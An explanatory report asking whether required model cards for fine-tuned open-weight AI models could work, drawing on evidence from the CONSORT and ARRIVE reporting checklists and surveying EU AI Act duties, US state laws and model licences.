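# Can documentation rules for fine-tuned open AI models work? Evidence from research reporting checklists

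## What are reporting checklists and model cards?

A reporting checklist is a list of the facts that researchers should state when they publish a given type of study. Medical researchers have used such checklists since the 1990s and animal researchers since 2010. Model cards are newer and less strict. A model card is a short document, published alongside an AI model by its maker, that describes how the model was made, what it is for and how it performed in tests. Many models shared online are altered copies of other people's models, and often these copies are "fine-tuned", meaning trained further on new data. A law or a website that hosts models could require a card for every copy. Medical authors have faced much the same requirement for three decades, and researchers have measured the results, so medicine is a sensible place to look for evidence on whether required cards would be usable.

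### CONSORT and ARRIVE

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a research paper should report, usually with a companion document that explains each item. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance. It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version has 30 items, from the wording of the title to the trial's limitations, and a flow diagram of how many participants joined, dropped out and entered the final analysis.

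The people who write these guidelines are mostly researchers and journal editors. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the latest revision in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They collected published comments on the 2010 version, drew up a list of possible changes and surveyed 317 people online over three rounds, asking how far they agreed with including each item. Most (198) were statisticians or other methodologists, 47 were journal editors and 17 were patient representatives, with some people holding more than one role. Thirty invited experts then reviewed the items at a two-day meeting in March 2023, and a smaller group settled the wording that April. The revision added seven items, completely changed three and removed one.

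The animal counterpart is ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments). A working group under a British research body, the National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research, wrote it in 2010. An international group revised it in 2020, largely because most papers still left out important parts of it, even though more than a thousand journals had endorsed it (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020, *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*). The group suspected that journals lacked the resources to enforce the whole list, so it had experts from 19 countries rank the items by how much each one helps a reader judge whether a finding is reliable. The top-ranked items became the "Essential 10", the minimum for any paper. The other 11 form a "Recommended Set" that journals can phase in later.

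Authors fill in the checklist when they submit a paper, noting where in the manuscript each item is reported. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend this for CONSORT. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the journal PLOS ONE tried it with ARRIVE in 2015. The journal's staff asked authors for the page on which they had addressed each item. Such a form lists page numbers but doesn't describe the methods, so somebody has to turn to page 6 to see what an entry such as "randomisation, p. 6" refers to. Checking papers this way is slow. To score those in the experiment, Hair and colleagues broke the guideline into 108 questions, had two trained reviewers answer them for each paper, and brought in a third to settle disagreements. This scoring measures completeness, which is the share of required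 items that a document reports, in a reader's judgement.

CONSORT is meant to make trial reports complete, and a report can satisfy every item by candidly describing a bad design. The checklist contains no instructions for running a trial, and its developers warn against using it as a quality score.

### Why researchers wanted them

Most readers of a trial have only the paper to go on. In 1996 the statistician Doug Altman wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done", a line the CONSORT group still quotes. If a paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled patients who dropped out, for example, nobody can tell a sound result from an artefact, and other researchers cannot repeat the work.

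There is also a statistical reason, which is that trials with missing safeguards tend to show larger effects. The safeguard researchers have examined most often is allocation concealment, which prevents the staff who enrol patients from finding out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who could find out might hold back a frail patient until the favoured treatment had gone to someone sturdier, and the groups would then differ from the start. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled seven studies that compared trials with and without adequate concealment in the same clinical setting, and found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97). If a drug that lowers the odds of a bad outcome had an odds ratio of 0.80 in well-concealed trials, the other trials would on average give 0.90 × 0.80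 = 0.72, making the drug look better than it is.

The comparison combines trials that concealed the allocation badly with trials that did not make clear whether or how they concealed it, so it cannot separate the effect of bad conduct from that of unclear reporting. The pattern is also inconsistent. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) found a significant link between poor or unclear concealment and larger effects in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only 1 of 6 studies of continuous outcomes.

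The evidence is thinner for animal experiments. Hirst, Howick and colleagues (2014), in *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, pooled 30 systematic reviews and found that randomised studies showed effects only 0.07 standard deviations smaller. *A methodological review with meta-epidemiological analysis of preclinical systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found no link between effect size and randomisation, blinding of assessors or the three other features that could be tested. The argument from inflated effects is therefore decent for medicine but shaky for animal research. Altman's argument holds in both fields because it depends only on readers wanting to know what happened.

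### One item worked through: who went into which group

Item 17a of CONSORT 2025 reads "Who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used". Item 18 covers the mechanism that kept the sequence secret until each patient had joined. For 17a, Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist*, expect a report to name the person or group who made the sequence, the method, and any software.

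*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reprints an Iranian trial's adequate answer to both items as a model. Trained staff at a clinic in Kashan made the sequence with computer-generated random numbers from a named program, and the investigators hid the assignments in sequentially numbered, sealed, opaque packages. Another team in the same collection took much stronger precautions, lining its envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read the contents against a strong light, and filming each envelope so that a second researcher could confirm it was still sealed when the patient's name went on it.

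An inadequate answer is "Patients were randomly allocated to two groups." The sentence may be true, but a reader cannot tell from it how the patients were allocated. Hopewell and colleagues explain that authors have also used the word "random" for alternating patients between treatments, or for sorting them by hospital number or date of birth, all of which staff can predict.

Animal researchers also have difficulty with the word "random". *Reporting animal research*, the explanatory document for ARRIVE 2.0, does not count taking whichever mouse comes to hand as randomisation, even though it can feel random, because human judgement influences the choice. *Whole Animal Experiments Should Be More Like Human Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a survey of 271 animal papers, none of which adequately described the randomisation procedure, and criticises the first version of ARRIVE for not explicitly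 requiring those details. Item 4a of the 2020 version requires authors to state whether they randomised and, if so, how they generated the sequence. "We did not randomise" is therefore a complete answer, and more useful than "animals were randomly assigned", which leaves out the method.

### Open models and what people do to them

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model does its task well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the developers of most "open" models publish the weights but not the training code and data. People can run and alter such a model without knowing what went into it.

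Developers can alter an existing model, called the base model, in several ways, each of which is a derivation step. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on new data, such as a few thousand customer-service conversations, which changes its weights. A method that takes less computation is to leave those weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which users load together with the base model. Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them, and may involve no new data. Compression, most often through quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy.

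Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models (a "model hub"), has a field where uploaders can name the base model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site classifies the relationship to the base model as one of four kinds (finetune, adapter, merge or quantized) and guesses the kind if the uploader doesn't give it. OpenCSG's *Model Tree*, from another hub, uses nearly the same categories.

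A model can also go through several of these steps in turn. Hugging Face's example of merging combines two models, one of which appears to descend from a model by the French company Mistral, since it has "mistral-7b" in its name. Someone else could fine-tune the merged model, and another person could then compress the result. That last person would know exactly what the compression involved, but would know only what the others wrote down about the earlier steps.

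### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a team based mainly at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. They worried that developers were releasing systems whose failures were discovered only after the systems had hurt people. They cite Joy Buolamwini, who as a graduate student at MIT discovered that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The main part of the card is therefore a set of test results that the developer breaks down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. Other sections cover the model's details, its intended and unsuitable uses, the training and test data, ethical considerations and caveats.

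Mitchell and colleagues compared model cards to TRIPOD, a medical guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. Hugging Face later added model cards to its site as text files with a header of machine-readable fields. Its *LLM Course documentation* tells users that they can publish a model without a card, or with a card that omits some sections.

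The first worked example in the 2018 paper is a card for a fine-tuned model that detects smiles in photographs. Under "Model Details", the card records that the developers fine-tuned a face-recognition network to sort smiling faces from unsmiling ones. It does not name that network or the photographs used to train it. None of the nine sections has a prompt for a base model, which fits a design that treats each model as made entirely by its developer. On Hugging Face today, one line in the header with the base model's identifier would supply most of the missing information, though it would not specify which revision of the base the developer used.

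A card for a fine-tuned model can refer to the base model's card for whatever has stayed the same, provided that card exists and is good enough. The new card should identify the exact base model, give the source, amount and filtering of the new data, and describe the method, including whether the maker changed all the weights or trained an adapter. It should also report any change in safety behaviour, such as which requests the model refuses, and results on the same tests for both models, so that readers can see what fine-tuning improved and what it made worse.

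Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with an overlapping list that also includes any model that wrote training text for the new one. Developers often train one model on another's output, and the new model may pick up the other's refusal behavior along with its knowledge, but a field for the base model will not reveal this connection. The list can be shorter for compressed copies. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to link such a copy to its base model and to document differences in performance.

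Safety behaviour is a good example of what an item on such a list would need to cover. Worded like a CONSORT item, it might read "How the model's safety behaviour compares with that of its base model, and how the maker tested this". The item matters because developers usually train a base model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and further training can make it refuse less reliably even when the new data are harmless.

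An adequate answer, invented here for illustration, would be: "We sent the same 300 harmful requests to the base model and to ours, with identical settings. The base model refused 285 and ours refused 214. Two people read every reply, and the requests and replies are in the repository." A reader can repeat that test, dispute the choice of requests, or decide that 214 is too few. An inadequate answer is "may generate harmful content", which Chae and colleagues give as an example of the disclaimers they found in current cards. It is as uninformative as the bare word "random", because it is true of nearly every language model and identifies neither a test nor a failure. "We did not test this" would be more informative. Even "More Information Needed" would be slightly better, because it at least makes the gap visible. The standard template supplies that phrase, and some cards on Hugging Face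 still have it even in the line for the developer's name.

Checklists and model cards both require readers who were not there to trust an account written by the person who did the work. The writer faces little consequence for leaving something out unless somebody checks. When an entry is vague, readers cannot tell whether the work was poor or only poorly described. A medical journal editor can hold back a paper until the authors supply the missing information, whereas an uploader can publish a model with no card at all. However, anyone who downloads the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base can rerun the safety test, while nobody can rerun the allocation of patients in a finished trial.

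## Which rules require documentation of fine-tuned open models?

As of December 2026, very few rules require people who fine-tune open-weight models to document the result. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed documentation law for AI models, but it covers fine-tuners only when the extra training is very large. A California law on training data does cover fine-tuning. The remaining rules are in licences, which mostly require people to credit the base model or keep a notice.

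### The EU's documentation duties

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, and other developers can build it into their products. Nobody can list every task that would qualify, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, uses a rule of thumb. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model with about a billion parameters (the individual weights) typically reaches that figure when trained on a large amount of data.

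The amount of training text matters as much as the size of the model. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls just short of the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² operations, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

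The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. A provider can be a company or a single person, inside or outside the EU. When someone uploads a model to a hub, the provider is the uploader, not the hub. Supplying a model counts only if done "in the course of a commercial activity", which probably excludes some hobbyists.

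Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it scored, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give information to "downstream providers", the companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the Commission.

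Only the summary of training content has to be public. Providers can keep the technical documentation in their files until an official asks for it, whereas anyone can read a model card before downloading the model.

The Commission also endorses a voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign and use to demonstrate compliance. The code's documentation section, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, comes with a Model Documentation Form. The form labels each item as intended for downstream providers, the Commission's AI Office or national authorities. Signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The code only encourages them to consider publishing any of it. Unlike the original 2018 model card, the form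 has an entry for "model dependencies", where a provider who started from someone else's general-purpose model names that model and its version.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. The European Commission explains the difference by saying that an open release reveals a good deal about the model, but not necessarily anything about the data or how the developer handled copyright.

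To qualify for the exemption, a provider must still publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to integrate it into a system. A competent model card would meet most of these requirements, so a provider who wants to avoid the private paperwork has to publish something close to one. A provider who uploads weights with a blank card would not qualify.

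Many open-weight models fail the other conditions. Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for the exemption. This category is for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model also does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires companies with very many users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama 3 licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so those models appear not to qualify even though people can download the weights. A licence may still require credit to the original developer, and may prohibit particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

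A provider can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. It loses the exemption if it bills businesses while letting academics use the model free, or if it offers the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also ends the exemption, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. Providers can offer optional paid support without losing the exemption.

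### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

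For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give an approximation:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. The factor of six comes from training, which takes roughly two operations per parameter to pass each token through the model and four more to calculate how the weights should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and someone then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million English words.

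- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- Threshold, one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations.
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The fine-tuning is 50,000 times too small to count. Both calculations contain the same number of parameters, so only the number of training tokens matters. This fine-tuner would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. Repeated passes over the same data count each time, but three passes over the 100 million tokens would still fall short by a factor of almost 17,000.

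The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models. Training on a given amount of text takes more computation in a large model than in a small one, so large models would have reached a fixed threshold first.

A fine-tuner may be unable to find out how much computation went into training the original model, for instance because the developer never disclosed the number of tokens. If the fine-tuner cannot estimate it either, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold would correspond to about 700 billion tokens, roughly 7,000 times the number in the example.

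A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. The technical documentation describes what changed, and the copyright policy and the summary of training content cover the new data. This works only if the base model's documentation exists and readers can get it, as with a model card that refers back to the base model's card. If the base model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk.

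The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. It expects more people to cross it as they use more computation to modify models. Well-funded companies that continue training a base model on trillions of tokens may do so, but someone who adapts a model to answer customer-service questions seems unlikely to.

The guidelines do not settle how the one-third test applies to merged models. Under an annex to the guidelines, providers should include the computation behind all the combined weights in a merged model's cumulative total, which matters for systemic risk. If the same method applied to the one-third test, averaging two models that had each taken 7.2 × 10²³ operations would exceed the threshold threefold, though the averaging itself might take minutes. If only the averaging counted, hardly any merge would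 come near the threshold.

The test also does not measure what a reader of a model card wants to know. A short run of further training can weaken a model's refusals, as explained in the previous section, and the amount of computation used is a poor guide to whether that has happened. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a modification that used little computation as significant, but it has not provided a second test for doing so.

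### Who documents the model below the threshold?

Small modifications to a model may go undocumented. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a fine-tuned model can have different biases and risks from its base, and that the Act's transparency aims suffer if no one in the chain updates the documentation. On Orrick's reading, the guidelines imply that the original provider stays responsible for small modifications, even those made by others. Yet the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider anything.

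Orrick's remedy is a contract that requires the original provider's customers to report their modifications and supply documentation. That could work for a company with a few hundred paying customers, but an open release has no customer list. Orrick also warns that extra licence conditions could disqualify the provider from the open-source exemption. So in the most common case, the provider of an open base model is exempt from writing technical documentation, and the person who fine-tunes it is not a provider. Article 53 then requires only the base model's copyright policy and training summary.

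Orrick mentions one way the Act could cover more fine-tuners. General EU guidance on product rules suggests that a company that markets a modified product under its own name takes over the original maker's responsibilities. Almost everyone who uploads a fine-tuned model gives it a new name under their own account, so applying this guidance to models would cover a very large number of people. But this reading fits poorly with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change.

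Somebody who turns a fine-tuned model into a product may have other duties. The Act has separate documentation rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules apply to the finished system, however much computation went into it, but they have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

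Negotiators decided in May that the amendment would keep the original date for enforcing Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission listed the same duties as before: documentation for authorities and downstream providers, a copyright policy and a training summary.

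### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include demanding information, testing models, ordering a model off the market, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Within weeks, the AI Office used the power to demand information. Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex on 26 August that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give a later date, probably because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame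 des informations* (2026) and similar reports appeared on 1 September.

The requests covered security and copyright, according to an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent theft of the weights and how much access they allow outside testers. It sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. The Commission chose developers who had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal enquiries.

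A year after the duty to publish a summary began, the Commission still had a sizeable list of companies to follow up with. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official had already complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. Neither account gives the total number of providers with this duty, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the figure of 30. The list also mixes companies that published nothing with companies that failed to reply.

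The Commission probably started with the summary because anyone can check a provider's website for one, whereas the AI Office has to request a provider's technical documentation to see it. Providers can be penalized for not responding to a formal request. The European Commission's *Article 91* also requires each request to set a deadline and state the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

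On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could go further in extreme cases and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, connects his remark with recent incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. None of these accounts mentions a request to somebody who had fine-tuned another developer's model. Under the one-third test, the Commission would have few such people to ask. The AI Office has opened a channel through which companies can report the provider of a model they build on, but a company that finds a fine-tuned model with an empty model card usually has no provider to report for the changes made in fine-tuning.

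### Laws in American states

California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, comes closer to covering ordinary fine-tuned models. Since 1 January 2026, a developer who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post a description of the training data online, even if the system is free. The law defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" such a system for public use. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

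California's law has no computation threshold and no exemption for open models. A person who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens and offers it to the public could therefore have a duty in California but not in the EU. The description has twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned the data or used synthetic data. Since the law refers to data used "by the developer", a fine-tuner presumably describes only the new data and leaves the base model's data to whoever trained it.

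The law has limited value to someone choosing a model. Its twelve items are all about data, so the developer need not name the base model, report any test, or disclose a change in what the model refuses to do. It is also unclear whether a bare file of weights on a hub counts as a "system". The law contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices. The AI company xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on.

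Three newer state laws on advanced AI are aimed at a handful of large companies and don't cover ordinary fine-tuners. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the total for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its heaviest requirements, including a published safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also covers large frontier developers, who will need independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

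### What licences require

A licence can apply to fine-tuners whom no regulator would notice, because it sets the terms for using the base model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is among the more demanding. Anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 3.1 must include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The naming rule also applies to people who don't use Llama's weights but train another model on its output. A hub's field for the base model does not record that kind of connection.

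Many other open models carry Apache 2.0, a licence written for software. People who pass on a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. They do not have to describe the change, so "this file has been modified" would be enough. The MIT licence requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A careful reader could often identify the base model's developer from those notices, though perhaps not the model or the version. Licence information also tends to get lost when models are modified several times in succession.

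None of these licences requires developers who fine-tune a model to describe the new training data or test the new model. The licences are also private agreements, so normally only the base model's owner can enforce them, and the owner may have little reason to take action against someone over a missing line of text. Users who need to know where the model came from usually have no legal claim.

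## How fully do researchers follow reporting checklists?

Most researchers follow reporting checklists only in part. Reports of medical trials are much more complete than they were in the 1980s, but many still omit basic facts about how patients were assigned to treatments. Very few papers in any field satisfy every item on their checklist. Papers in journals that endorse CONSORT are more complete than papers elsewhere, but existing comparisons cannot show how much of that difference comes from endorsement.

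### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Endorsing a reporting guideline may commit a journal to very little. *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) is a review for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It counted a journal as an endorser if the journal recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, supported it in an editorial, or required authors to submit the checklist. The review combined 50 earlier evaluations, which together had scored 16,604 trial reports.

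The review's two main comparisons were between endorsing and non-endorsing journals (29 evaluations), and between the same journals before and after endorsement (11 evaluations). Each covered 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four detailed questions about blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment), and a total score.

In the first comparison, 25 of the 27 outcomes favoured endorsing journals. The 99% confidence interval excluded "no difference" for five of them: the scientific background, the sample size calculation, the method of generating the random sequence, allocation concealment and the total score. The typical outcome had data from only six evaluations, so some of the other 20 differences may be real but too uncertain to confirm.

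The largest effect was for allocation concealment, which was adequately described 1.81 times as often in endorsing journals as elsewhere (pooled relative risk, 99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). In the raw counts, 393 of 876 reports in endorsing journals (45%) described it adequately, against 329 of 1,520 elsewhere (22%), a ratio of about 2.1. The pooled figure is lower because it averages the ratios within each of 16 evaluations. Multiplying the 22% by the pooled figure gives an estimate of 39% for endorsing journals, with a range of 27% to 56%. On either calculation, more than half of the reports in endorsing journals probably left readers unable to tell how the researchers had concealed the allocation.

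The before-and-after comparison rests on less evidence. Seven outcomes improved significantly, including the item on how many participants entered each analysis, which rose from 38% of reports to 76%. But three of the seven results came from a single evaluation each. Estimates for another seven outcomes, five of them about blinding, were in the direction of worse reporting. Allocation concealment did not improve significantly, and sequence generation narrowly missed significance (relative risk 1.46, interval 0.99 to 2.16). Only the scientific background and the total score improved significantly in both comparisons.

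### Why endorsement may not be the cause

Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those with more staff and stricter editors may be more likely to do so. Such journals would probably publish fuller reports anyway. In *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017) found that allocation concealment was unclear in 38% of trials in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite their articles) of 10 or more, compared with 73% in journals with no impact factor. If high-impact journals are more common among those that endorse CONSORT, the endorsing journals will have better reporting on average even if endorsement has no effect.

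Comparing a journal's papers from before and after it endorsed a checklist removes most of that problem, but reporting may have improved over those years anyway. Dechartres and colleagues found that reporting of randomisation improved over time in every type of journal they examined. A better design would subtract the improvement in non-endorsing journals from the improvement in endorsing ones. Turner and colleagues collected some data of this kind, but too little to pool.

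Only four of the 53 publications in the review reported any adjustment for such differences. The reviewers therefore used 99% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%, which makes chance findings rarer but doesn't correct for systematic differences between the journals. None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment, though researchers have since run randomised trials of measures journals can take.

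The comparison could also understate what a firmly applied checklist would achieve. Authors may follow CONSORT without being asked, which narrows the gap between the groups. Many endorsing journals may also never check whether authors comply. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a shorter account of the review, describes endorsement as a weak intervention so far because journals do not give authors a clear message. Three of its five authors declared that they were running the CONSORT group at the time, so they had some stake in that reading.

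Later work supports the point about unclear messages. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) warns that a journal may endorse a guideline without telling its authors directly. It also cites surveys in which the share of journals endorsing CONSORT rose from 22% in 2003 to 43% in 2014.

For most other guidelines, there is almost no evidence on how journal endorsement affects reporting. In *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals’ endorsement* (2014), Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues identified 101 guidelines besides CONSORT. They found evaluations of endorsement for only nine, which did not include ARRIVE, and only seven of those had usable data. Almost every item showed no significant difference between endorsing and non-endorsing journals, but a typical comparison included only 85 papers,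 and a typical before-and-after comparison only 20. Samples this small could easily miss a real improvement. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether endorsement improves reporting.

### Thirty years of trial reports

Long-run audits show that reporting of some items has clearly improved, whatever the cause. Dechartres and colleagues used judgements that Cochrane reviewers had already made about 20,920 trials. Those reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias on a given point as "unclear" when the report contains too little information to judge it, so the share of unclear ratings roughly measures poor reporting.

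The share of trials with unclear sequence generation fell from 69% in 1986–1990 to 31% in 2011–2014, and the share with unclear allocation concealment fell from 70% to 45%. The later figures may slightly understate how many trial reports are incomplete, because some reviewers ask trial authors for missing details before rating a trial.

An audit by software reached a similar ranking at much lower levels. Kilicoglu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials*, trained a model to recognise sentences that address CONSORT items. They compared trials from 1966–1990 with trials from 2010–2018:

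- Description of the treatments: 79% to 88%.
- Sequence generation: 11% to 42%.
- Allocation concealment: 5% to 19%.

Human reviewers could judge allocation concealment in 55% of recent trials, while the software found it in 19%. Part of the gap may come from sentences the software missed. The two audits also covered different trials, since the human ratings exist only for trials that Cochrane reviewers had selected. The exact reporting rate is therefore uncertain, but in both audits allocation concealment was reported less often than the other randomisation item. Authors already described their treatments fairly well before CONSORT existed, and the large gains came in items that had rarely been reported.

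Kilicoglu and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.16) between a journal's impact factor and the number of checklist items its trial reports covered, so prestige may explain less of the gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals than the figures on allocation concealment suggest. But impact factor is a poor measure of how strictly a journal edits its papers.

Most authors who describe their randomisation do not seem to credit the checklist. In *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021) searched trial reports and found that only 20% of those from 2010 to 2018 named CONSORT. That is about half the share that described sequence generation in the other software audit. Some authors may have used the checklist without naming it. Others may have learned to describe randomisation from colleagues, or added the detail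 when a peer reviewer asked.

### Animal studies

Animal research appears to follow reporting checklists less fully, although many journals have endorsed ARRIVE since 2010. Audits of individual fields have generally found poor reporting, but their findings differ on whether it has improved.

*Machine perfusion of the liver and in vivo animal models* compared papers on liver experiments from before and after 2010. The later papers reported all but four items more often, yet the average paper scored 38.4 out of 78 points and none reached the maximum. The review did not compare endorsing with non-endorsing journals, so the improvement may have nothing to do with ARRIVE. *Milestones in Mandibular Bone Tissue Engineering*, a small review of jawbone repair in large animals, is more positive. It describes a marked improvement since 2010, and most of the seriously incomplete papers date from before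 then.

Reporting looks worse in other fields. *Reporting preclinical gene therapy studies in the field of Niemann-Pick type C* examined papers on a rare inherited disease. All of them dated from 2017 or later, and none contained the minimum information. *Extracellular Vesicles Are Associated With Biological, Mechanical, and Structural Tendon Healing Metrics* found no significant relationship between a paper's year and its score, but all the papers were from after 2018, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Together, these audits suggest that reporting has improved slowly and unevenly from a low starting point.

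Recent audits against the 2020 revision show which facts authors omit. *Animal models in preclinical metastatic breast cancer immunotherapy research* reviewed 108 studies. Of these, 73 said that the researchers had randomised the animals, but none gave the method, which the revision also asks for. None explained their sample size. All 108 did report the study design, outcome measures, statistical methods and results.

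The melanoma review *Reshaping the Battlefield* found a similar split, with all 58 studies describing their design and outcome measures but many not mentioning randomisation. Orthodontic studies did somewhat better on sample size. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* covered 384 studies from 2018 to 2023, and 32% of them lacked a sample size calculation. The revised checklist appeared partway through that period, so some of the studies could not have used it.

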